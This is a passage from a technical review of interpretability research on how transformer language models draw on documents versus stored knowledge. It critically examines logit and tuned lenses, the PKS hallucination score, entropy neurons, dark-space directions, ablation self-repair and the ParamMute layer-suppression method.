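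*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* corrects for both problems with a trained translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$q_l^{\text{tuned}}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(A_l x + b_l)\big)$$

The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \parallel q_l^{\text{tuned}}(x_l)\big)$$

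over a large sample of text, where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final prediction. The vector $b_l$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, and $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the output layer. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the true next word, the translator has no incentive to learn facts that the model itself doesn't use.

To measure the bias of the logit lens, the researchers averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over many positions in ordinary text, both for the lens at each layer and for the final output. They then computed the KL divergence between each layer's averages and those of the final output. This bias can be zero even if the lens gets individual predictions wrong, as long as the errors cancel out in the average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 2021 model, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits,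 the final output gives its tokens, on geometric average, 16 times the probability that the lens gives them. By comparison, the divergence between the averaged final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models is just 0.0068 bits.

A bias this large has to disappear between the early layers and the output. The layers that remove it change the reading on every prompt, and PKS counts their share of the change even though this correction has nothing to do with the question. If the correction were equally large for every answer, it wouldn't affect how a detector ranks them, but nobody has shown that it is.

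In more than half the layers of BLOOM and of the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters), the logit lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read instead of a plausible next one. The tuned lens gave better predictions on both models and on GPT-Neo. It also seems to rely on much the same information as the model. At layer 18 of a small Pythia model, researchers found the directions that most affected the tuned lens's predictions and erased them from the residual stream one at a time. The effects on the lens and on the model's final output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

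These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and none appears in the main PKS studies. *LLM Microscope* compared the two lenses in 2025 on three Llama models, using questions without documents. For each layer, it computed the entropy of the reading, the rank and log-probability of the token the model then produced, and whether that token was among the most likely. It then trained classifiers on these features to predict whether the answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC of these classifiers and of others trained on PKS at every layer. TriviaQA asks open questions, and MMLU is multiple-choice.

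| Benchmark | Features | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Logit lens | 0.790 | 0.847 | 0.835 |
| TriviaQA | Tuned lens | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| TriviaQA | PKS | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| MMLU | Logit lens | 0.798 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| MMLU | Tuned lens | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.760 |
| MMLU | PKS | 0.537 | – | 0.543 |

The logit lens did slightly better than the tuned lens in all six comparisons. This suggests that the tuned lens isn't needed to detect errors in Llama models, but it doesn't show that the two lenses give the same readings. A classifier can learn a separate cutoff for each layer, so a bias that is constant across prompts hardly affects it. ReDeEP's detector adds up raw distances, so it can't adjust for the bias.

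*LLM Microscope* computed PKS only with the logit lens, although it had tuned lenses for these three models, so it doesn't show how much the tuned lens would change the score. The standard tuned lens has one translator per block, but PKS also uses the state in the middle of the block, before the feed-forward layer. One could train a second translator for that state, but its bias $b$ would include whatever the feed-forward layer adds on average, so a layer that added the same vector to every prompt would score about zero. With a single translator for both states, the same layer could still get a high score. Sharing a translator is feasible, because translators transfer to neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy.

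A tuned lens might also show an answer before the model has retrieved it, because the lens is trained to predict what the later layers will do. If "Colosseum" at one depth usually leads to "Rome" at the end, the lens may learn to produce "Rome" from the state before the feed-forward layer that retrieves it. That layer would then appear to have added little.

### The same output in a longer stream

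Because the final normalisation rescales the whole residual stream, what a layer adds counts in proportion to what is already there. Suppose the stream has only two entries, which become the logits of Madrid and Rome after the normalisation has rescaled the vector to length 5. A feed-forward layer adds $(-1, 1)$, once to a short vector and once to a vector four times as long that points the same way:

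| Before the layer | After the layer | Madrid, with normalisation | JSD | Madrid, without normalisation | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.111 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.111 |
| (16, 12) | (15, 13) | 0.73 → 0.62 | 0.007 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.022 |

With normalisation, both vectors start from the same prediction, and the layer adds the same update to each. This makes Rome the leading answer for the short vector, while Madrid stays well ahead for the long one. The JSD is about 17 times smaller for the long vector because, for small changes, it shrinks roughly with the square of the change. If the residual stream grows as layers add to it, a late layer has to add a longer vector than an early one to get the same PKS. Comparisons of PKS between layers, and between answers whose residual streams differ in length, therefore partly reflect that length.

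Leaving out the normalisation doesn't solve this. The layer then changes the gap between the two logits by 2 in both rows, but the longer vector starts from a much more confident prediction, so its probabilities still change less. Sun and colleagues include the final normalisation in their formula for PKS. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream, as does *LLM Microscope* in its definition of the logit lens. The code for these two papers may still normalise the states first. If it doesn't, the three papers report different quantities under the name PKS, and their scores and thresholds aren't comparable.

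### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Some neurons in a feed-forward layer affect the prediction almost entirely through normalisation. A neuron here is one entry of the layer's expanded vector, together with the value vector it multiplies. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually long value vectors that hardly changed any logit directly. This was puzzling because weight decay should have shrunk these vectors unless they were useful.

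*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these entropy neurons do. The smallest GPT-2 has a residual stream of 768 entries, and its unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. This makes the residual stream longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it. The gaps between the logits become smaller, and the model becomes less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens.

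If the vector in the two-entry example has a third entry, which the unembedding matrix multiplies by zero, an entropy neuron can change the vector from $(4, 3, 0)$ to $(4, 3, 12)$ and its length from 5 to 13. After rescaling, the logits are 1.54 and 1.15 instead of 4 and 3, and Madrid's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.59. The JSD would be zero without normalisation, but with it the JSD is 0.010, more than when the layer pushed the long vector towards Rome, although the neuron did nothing to favour either city.

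To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues measured each neuron's total effect by fixing the neuron at its average value and recording how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation's scaling factor constant, which left only the direct effect on the logits. The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons the direct effect was clearly smaller, and in some cases only a small fraction of the total. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

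One of these neurons is especially active when GPT-2 copies from its prompt. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens of text and then the same 100 tokens again, so that it could predict the second half by repeating the first. When they kept the neuron's activity from rising above its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron apparently keeps the model from assigning too much probability to the repetition continuing, which limits the loss when the repetition stops. When the researchers disabled the attention heads that do the copying, the neuron's activity fell almost to its first-half level.

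In this setting, a feed-forward layer changes the prediction because the model is copying. The normalised version of PKS would count that change as parametric knowledge. It would also count the effect of what Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. In a small Pythia model, these neurons moved uncertain predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. Both kinds of neuron have useful effects that depend on training, but neither adds a fact about the subject of the question.

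### When a prompt contradicts what the model has learned

Entropy neurons might also influence whether the model copies from the prompt at all. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models with prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat its beginning, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They classified each answer as coming from the prompt (Japanese), from the weights (English) or from neither. They then set the entropy neurons in the last layer to their average values and checked which answers changed category. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

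The entropy neurons made up only 0.07% to 0.2% of the last layer. Fixing them changed the category of 0.1% to 1.0% of answers, depending on the model. This was more than nearly all the random sets managed in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, and more than 91% to 93% of them in the other two. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The table shows the share of answers, in percent, that switched to the one in the prompt, with the average for the random sets in brackets:

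| Model | From neither to the prompt | From the weights to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Fixing the entropy neurons turned more stored answers into copied ones than fixing random neurons did in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B. In the other three, the extra copied answers replaced answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the weights. In Llama-3-8B, another 3.1% of those answers switched to the stored one. So there is some evidence that the neurons limit copying, but little that they generally determine whether answers come from the prompt or the weights.

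The change in confidence that Stolfo and colleagues described can't explain the result either, because the model always output its most likely token, and shrinking all the gaps between logits by the same factor doesn't change which token that is. The neurons must have altered the ranking in some other way, probably through the small amounts they still add to individual logits, though in some models a constant that the normalisation adds after rescaling could also contribute. The result also depends heavily on the value chosen for the neurons. Setting them three standard deviations above their average in Llama-3-8B changed the category of 99.5% of answers instead of 0.5%, which looks more like a breakdown of the model than a shift between two sources of knowledge.

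### Information that the logits barely show

Even an accurate readout of the next word captures only part of the information in the residual stream. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. Simple classifiers could recover almost everything about the scene from the residual stream, including the number of objects in the background. The final logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image.

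As the researchers included more of the highest logits, they could recover more details that the question hadn't asked about. These details would have little effect on the JSD, because tokens with tiny probabilities contribute very little to it. A feed-forward layer could add several facts about the Colosseum while the model is predicting a comma and still have a low PKS.

Other information hardly appears in the logits at all. Kuleshova and colleagues identify where it could be by applying a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix:

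$$W_U = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream. For each direction, the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains a singular value, the length of the logit vector that a step of length 1 in that direction produces. Kuleshova and colleagues take the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, 205 out of 4,096 in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and call them the dark space, a term from Nicola Cancedda's earlier work. Projecting a state $h$ onto these directions gives its dark component $h_d$, and subtracting that from $h$ leaves the visible remainder $h_\perp$.

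The dark space has some effect on the logits. In the final layer, the dark component accounts for 77% of the state's length in Qwen3-8B and 58% in Llama-3.1-8B, so even its weak effect adds up to 11% and 25% of the logit vector's length, respectively. In earlier layers, however, these directions can carry information to later layers without changing the logit lens's reading much, except through normalisation.

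Cancedda suggested that the dark space mainly serves the first token of the input, which many attention heads attend to when they have nothing useful to copy. Kuleshova and colleagues left that token unchanged in all their experiments and studied what the dark space does at all other tokens.

### Swapping the dark components

The researchers first tested copying by giving the models 128 sequences, each consisting of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. In four consecutive layers at a time, they replaced each state's dark component with the one from the same position in another sequence, then rescaled the state to its original length. If the dark component carried nothing that the model needed for copying, the swap should have made no difference.

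Replacing part of a model's state can do general damage, so as a control the researchers also swapped components along directions with mid-range singular values. For each group of layers, they chose just enough of these directions to raise the loss on Wikipedia text by as much as the dark swap did, to within 0.01. This took at least 205 directions and often far more, up to 3,690 of the 4,096 in Qwen3-8B.

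The dark swap reduced Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy almost to zero over a wide range of early and middle layers, whereas the control left it mostly intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dark swap reduced accuracy less, though still more than the control did. With the dark swap, both models mostly still predicted ordinary text better than much smaller models from the same families. The dark components therefore matter more for copying than their effect on general prediction suggests.

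The next experiment compared copying with recall. NQ-Swap and ConflictQA are sets of questions with a passage that states a false answer, and the correct response for this test is to follow the passage. Cities, Sports and Celebrity contain yes-or-no questions without a passage. These prompts differ in length, so the researchers shuffled the dark components between positions within each prompt instead of exchanging them between prompts. They again matched the control to the damage on Wikipedia text. The table shows how often the model preferred the target answer when they shuffled components in layers 20 to 23:

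| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, intact | Control | Dark | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Control | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark components mostly stops the model from following the passage but hardly affects its answers from memory. The control intervention lowers accuracy from memory but has little effect on the use of the passage, so general damage can't explain both results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dark shuffle has a much weaker effect and the control has almost none, so Qwen may rely on the dark space more than other models do.

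However, the two kinds of question differ in more than the source of the answer. A passage has many positions with different content, and mixing them up may do more harm than shuffling the few tokens of a short question. The questions without a passage also contain the answer, as in "Is the city of Tokyo in Japan?", so the model only has to recognise a fact, not produce it. Asking for the stored answer to the same NQ-Swap questions, with an irrelevant passage of equal length, would have made the comparison fairer.

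The researchers also tracked a third answer to the NQ-Swap questions, a plausible name that was neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. Shuffling the dark components made the stored answer and this third answer more likely by almost exactly the same amount. The model used the passage less, but did not specifically use its memory more. This is a problem for any score that treats stored knowledge and use of the document as opposite ends of one scale, because a model can use less of one without using more of the other.

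Enlarging the dark component in these layers, at the expense of the visible one, made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama-3.1-8B the gain peaked at a change of about 20% and then declined. Shrinking the dark component made them follow the passage less often. This fits poorly with the finding that entropy neurons, which also write in dark directions, restrain copying. But those neurons are in the last layer, where only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix can use what they write, whereas in the middle layers, attention heads and feed-forward layers still read the whole state. The experiments replaced the combined output of all the earlier layers, so they don't show how much of the dark component comes from feed-forward layers.

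### PKS and the dark share as detectors

Kuleshova and colleagues turned this finding into a hallucination detector called DarkLens. In place of ECS, it uses the dark component's share of the state's length at a single layer $l^*$, which they call the Dark Matter Ratio:

$$\text{DMR}(h) = \frac{\lVert h_d \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_l(t) - \beta\, \text{DMR}\big(h_t^{\,l^*}\big)$$

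A high ratio counts as a sign that the model is using the document. Unlike ECS, the ratio is computed without attention weights. The researchers chose the layer, the number of dark directions, the feed-forward layers $F$ and the weight $\beta$ on validation data. They tested the detector on long answers to questions from MS MARCO (part of RAGTruth) and on one-sentence news summaries from XSum. The table gives the AUROC of each score alone and of both together. The last column shows the results for ReDeEP, which they ran on the same data.

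| Dataset | Model | PKS alone | Dark ratio alone | Both | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-13B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| XSum | Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| XSum | Gemma-3-4B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| XSum | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

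The dark ratio did better than PKS in five of the six cases, and adding PKS to it improved the result in only two. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B on XSum, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.65. PKS alone also reached 0.65 there, so the dark ratio added nothing to it, though Kuleshova and colleagues cite this case as evidence that the two scores complement each other. The combination beat both scores only for Gemma-3-4B, and by less than the variation between test runs.

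PKS looks better in these tests than in ReDeEP's own ablation, where ECS was the stronger score throughout RAGTruth. PKS alone matched or slightly outperformed the complete ReDeEP detector every time, though the gaps are again small compared with the variation between runs. Having more settings to tune on limited validation data may have hurt ReDeEP. The missing normalisation in the DarkLens formula could also have changed how well PKS works.

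The detector's advantage over simpler methods is also modest. On the MS MARCO questions, a score based only on the probabilities of the output tokens reached 0.75, 0.69 and 0.67 for the three models, compared with 0.77, 0.71 and 0.72 for DarkLens. The choice of dark directions seems to matter, however. Replacing them with the same number of directions from the middle of the range lowered the AUROC of the ratio to between 0.50 and 0.57 in the four cases tested.

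If a large dark component accompanies use of the document, it could also help explain why PKS is lower in truthful answers. In the example with three entries, a feed-forward layer that changes $(4, 3, 0)$ to $(3, 4, 0)$ has a PKS of 0.111. If the vector already has a dark entry of 12, the same layer changes $(4, 3, 12)$ to $(3, 4, 12)$, and its PKS is only 0.018. The layer adds the same thing in both cases, but normalisation shrinks the visible entries more when the dark entry is large. A truthful answer could therefore get a lower PKS than a hallucinated one even if the feed-forward layers contributed as much stored knowledge to both. One could measure how much this matters by computing PKS on the same answers with and without normalisation and checking whether removing it shrinks the difference between truthful and hallucinated ones.

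## Testing the score by changing or removing feed-forward layers

Even if a feed-forward layer raises "Rome" from 0.20 to 0.70, the model might not have answered "Madrid" without that layer, because later layers use its output. They might have cancelled the increase anyway, or raised "Rome" themselves if the layer had not. To find out, a researcher has to change or remove the layer and let the rest of the model run.

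### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind paper (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), uses two terms from causal inference. A layer's direct effect is how much the model's final output changes when that layer's output changes and all other layers' outputs are held fixed. Its total effect also includes the effect of later layers responding to the change.

A researcher can calculate the layer's direct effect on the logits without rerunning the model, by multiplying the layer's output by the unembedding matrix and holding the normalisation factor fixed. PKS differs slightly because it compares two whole readouts and normalises them at the layer's own depth. But neither measure accounts for what later layers do.

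Measuring the total effect requires a second run of the model. In ablation, the researcher replaces the layer's output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output from an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). Activation patching, which Pham and colleagues and Rana used in their studies of conflicting answers, instead uses the layer's output from a prompt chosen to differ in some relevant way. Kuleshova and colleagues' dark-space swaps also measure total effects.

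Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" and a researcher removes it. The total effect depends on what the later layers do:

| Later layers | Direct effect | Their response | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't depend on the layer | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Normally erase 1.4 of what it adds | −2.0 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Add 1.4 only when it is missing | −2.0 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Normally add another 3 in response to it | −2.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

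The two middle rows have the same total effect but describe different models. The layer's net contribution to the intact model's answer is only 0.6 with erasure but the full 2 with a backup, which the ablation does not show.

### How much later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct and total effects in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last position of each prompt, they calculated the layer's direct effect on the top token's logit. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

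For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two effects were poorly correlated except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so measuring only the direct effect would miss most of their influence.

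Two kinds of response explain much of the difference. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, which they call the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which often lowered the logit of the leading token in the intact model, lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted this token was removed. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

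Like entropy neurons, the second response can raise PKS without adding any stored fact. If attention has copied "Madrid" from the document, a late feed-forward layer may reduce that token's lead over the others just because it ranks first.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made smaller changes, removing one attention head at a time in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They used up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 directly to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

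Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal. No fixed correction would therefore turn a direct effect into a total effect.

Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, even in a model where no later attention or feed-forward layer could respond to them. The cause was normalisation. Let $S$ be the factor by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, and $S'$ the same factor after the ablation. The change in the correct token's logit $z$ is then

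$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by less and enlarges everything that is left. With a logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a head that contributed 0.5, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Shortening the stream by 2% makes up for more than half of the loss.

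Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise figure. Elsewhere, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

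The ratio also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in the smallest Pythia model that Rushing and Nanda tested, it was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on all tokens with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed, because otherwise the model may end up in a state that no real prompt could produce.

Individual feed-forward neurons also compensated for removed attention heads. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons often compensated by lowering the correct token's logit less than they did before the ablation. The neurons that responded varied with the prompt. These figures all come from removing attention heads, so compensation for a missing feed-forward layer could be larger or smaller.

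### Outputs that later layers erase

Direct readings can mislead even when nobody removes anything. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an extreme case in a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ at later points:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

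The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those heads together erased a median of about 91% of what the first head wrote. When the researchers removed the first head's output from the inputs that determine what these heads write, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the erasure was mostly a response to that output.

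One of their prompts ends "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". A direct reading of the early head gives "bottom" a higher score than "top". The reading stayed the same when the researchers gave the head unrelated text as input, so the higher score couldn't have come from the prompt. The later heads largely cancel this apparent contribution.

Here, attention heads did the erasing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute similar corrections in larger models mainly to feed-forward layers. They compared what neighbouring blocks add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, the two additions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of around −0.2. At that value, the second addition cancels about a fifth of the first if both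 are equally long. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and didn't appear in GPT-2 or Phi.

Patrawala and colleagues also doubled a block's output and found that the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next block often added some of it back, particularly early in the network. They warn that this self-repair between neighbouring blocks could have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

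If block 13 partly reverses a change made by block 12, both changes can raise PKS, and a detector that adds up 30 layers counts both. In Llama 3.1 8B, numbers, dates and punctuation had the most corrections, which is another reason answers with many dates could score higher. The size of this effect is unknown because cosine similarity covers every direction in the residual stream, including those that hardly affect the logits.

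### Recall at the subject and expression at the answer

Only layers at the answer's position can directly affect the answer. Whatever a layer writes at an earlier position must first pass through at least one attention head. But much of the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts concerns an earlier position, where they can affect the answer only indirectly.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the subject's embeddings so the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original internal states one at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. In GPT models, restoring the outputs of early to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had a large effect.

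In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between selected positions to find out how the information reaches the answer. Their results support the two-step account, in which feed-forward layers retrieve facts at the subject and attention later selects one. Information about the question reaches the end of the prompt before this selection.

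In the Colosseum example, "Rome" might enter the residual stream at the word "Colosseum" in block 8, together with facts about gladiators and arches. An attention head in block 20 copies it to the answer's position, but in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't convert into a high logit. The feed-forward layer in block 26 changes that form so that the logit becomes high, and "Rome" becomes the top prediction. Block 26 gets a high PKS, but the retrieval in block 8 gets no score because Sun and colleagues compute PKS only at the answer's tokens.

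Computing PKS at "Colosseum" too might not help, because a layer can add facts there without changing the next-word prediction much.

Late feed-forward layers can also do more than express an answer already present. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, one such layer turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". To test whether a late layer supplies a fact or expresses one retrieved earlier, one could ablate the early feed-forward layers only at the subject's last token and recompute PKS at the answer. If the late layer's score falls sharply, the layer depends on something retrieved earlier. If the score holds and the model still gives the stored answer, the late layer may have supplied the fact itself, though another early layer could also have compensated.

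Even a developer who had correctly located a fact wouldn't necessarily know which layer to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues rewrote facts by changing feed-forward weights at different depths in GPT-J and compared the results with causal tracing. The tracing results for a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. This can happen because tracing finds states that are enough to restore an answer, while an edit can succeed by changing the answer at any point in the model's computation. For the same reason, getting a model to follow its documents by suppressing a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the competing fact.

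### Choosing layers by how many neurons are active

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tested suppression on a much larger scale. They select feed-forward layers without using the vocabulary at all. With $m_i$ again for the coefficient of value vector $i$, and $n$ for the number of value vectors in the layer, the activation ratio at one token is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[m_i > 0]$$

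where the indicator is 1 if the coefficient is positive and 0 otherwise. This counts active neurons and ignores how strongly each is active. A layer with coefficients of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 has a ratio of 0.75, while one with 5, 0, 0 and 0 has a ratio of 0.25, although the second may change the prediction far more. The ratio and PKS could therefore rank layers quite differently.

Huang and colleagues averaged the ratio over each answer and selected the eight layers where it was most elevated in unfaithful answers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two larger models, the differences were concentrated between roughly 60% and 85% of the depth. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* computes PKS only in the last tenth of the layers, which is outside this range.

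The labels complicate the comparison. The researchers built their dataset, CoFaithfulQA, by asking the model each question five times without a document and keeping its most frequent answer. They labeled this answer unfaithful if two other language models agreed that it contradicted the document. Both groups consist of answers the model gave from memory, so a higher activation ratio in one group could reflect wrong or uncertain recall instead of more recall.

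ReDeEP measured the loss only on truthful answers in its tenfold amplification test. A follow-up test by Huang and colleagues provides better evidence because it also measured the loss on unfaithful answers. Weakening the selected layers made the unfaithful answers less likely, and strengthening the layers by 25% made them more likely. General damage to the model would probably have made them less likely in both cases. The appendix gives incompatible accounts of how weakening the layers affected the faithful answers. In one account they became more likely, and in the other slightly less likely.

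### How much the suppression contributes

The full ParamMute method sets the outputs of the eight layers, a quarter of the model's feed-forward layers, to zero. It then fine-tunes the model to answer from the document, with an extra objective that penalises the model if the correct answer is nearly as likely without the document as with it.

CoFaithfulQA draws on six question-answering datasets, and the tests use only questions where the model's stored answer contradicts the document. ConFiQA pairs questions with deliberately false documents. The table gives the percentage of responses that matched the document's answer or the stored one, averaged over the parts of each benchmark. KAFT is an earlier fine-tuning method that uses made-up documents.

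| Method | CoFaithfulQA, document | CoFaithfulQA, stored | ConFiQA, document | ConFiQA, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |
| ParamMute without suppression | 69.5 | 7.0 | – | – |
| ParamMute without fine-tuning | 68.6 | 6.3 | – | – |

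ParamMute's gain of 54.6 percentage points on ConFiQA is relative to the unmodified model. Ordinary fine-tuning achieves 51.9 of those points without suppressing anything, and KAFT follows the documents slightly more often than ParamMute. Part of the gain may also come from learning how to phrase answers. On the hardest part of ConFiQA, the unmodified model's responses matched the document's answer 4.5% of the time and the stored answer 13.5% of the time, so most matched neither.

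The last row is the strongest evidence for suppression. Removing the eight layers without fine-tuning raised agreement with the document by 5.2 points and lowered agreement with the stored answer by 4.6. ReDeEP's AARF couldn't show this because it also strengthened attention heads.

Once the model is fine-tuned, however, suppression barely increases its use of documents (from 69.47% to 69.54%). It still lowers the share of stored answers from 7.0% to 6.2%, but this difference is small enough that repeating the training run might change it.

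Huang and colleagues also removed other components before the same fine-tuning:

| Removed | Document's answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| The eight selected feed-forward layers | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention layers in the same blocks | 68.4 | 6.8 |
| The same blocks entirely | 62.5 | 6.0 |
| Feed-forward layers at the bottom | 62.3 | 7.2 |
| Feed-forward layers in the middle | 67.1 | 6.9 |
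| Random feed-forward layers | 67.7 | 7.2 |

The choice of layers matters mainly because removing other layers does more harm. Removing random layers reduced the use of documents by 1.8 points compared with removing nothing, and it didn't reduce the use of stored answers. The selected layers are the only group that the fine-tuned model could lose without following documents less. This fits the idea that they contribute stored knowledge, but it also shows that the model hardly needs them to read short answers out of a passage. Suppressing more of them didn't work, since agreement with the document dropped sharply at ten layers.

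### What the model loses without these layers

Huang and colleagues also tested the model on tasks for which they supplied no retrieved documents. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and CoQA contains conversational questions. They kept the weights trained with full suppression and varied how much of the eight layers' output the model received during the test. The scores are in percent:

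| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | ParamMute, layers off | ParamMute, layers at half strength | ParamMute, layers on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.1 | 9.9 | 54.4 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| CoQA | 50.9 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |

Nearly all of the average fall of about 20 points comes from GSM8K, which mainly tests multi-step arithmetic and requires hardly any facts about the world. Huang and colleagues take the fall as evidence that their method suppresses stored knowledge, but the layers evidently also do something other than recall facts, and suppressing them as "knowledge" layers removes that too. GPQA scores are weak evidence either way, because guessing among the four options would already score 25%. Asking the TriviaQA questions without documents, and counting how many the model still answered correctly, would have measured the loss of recall more directly.

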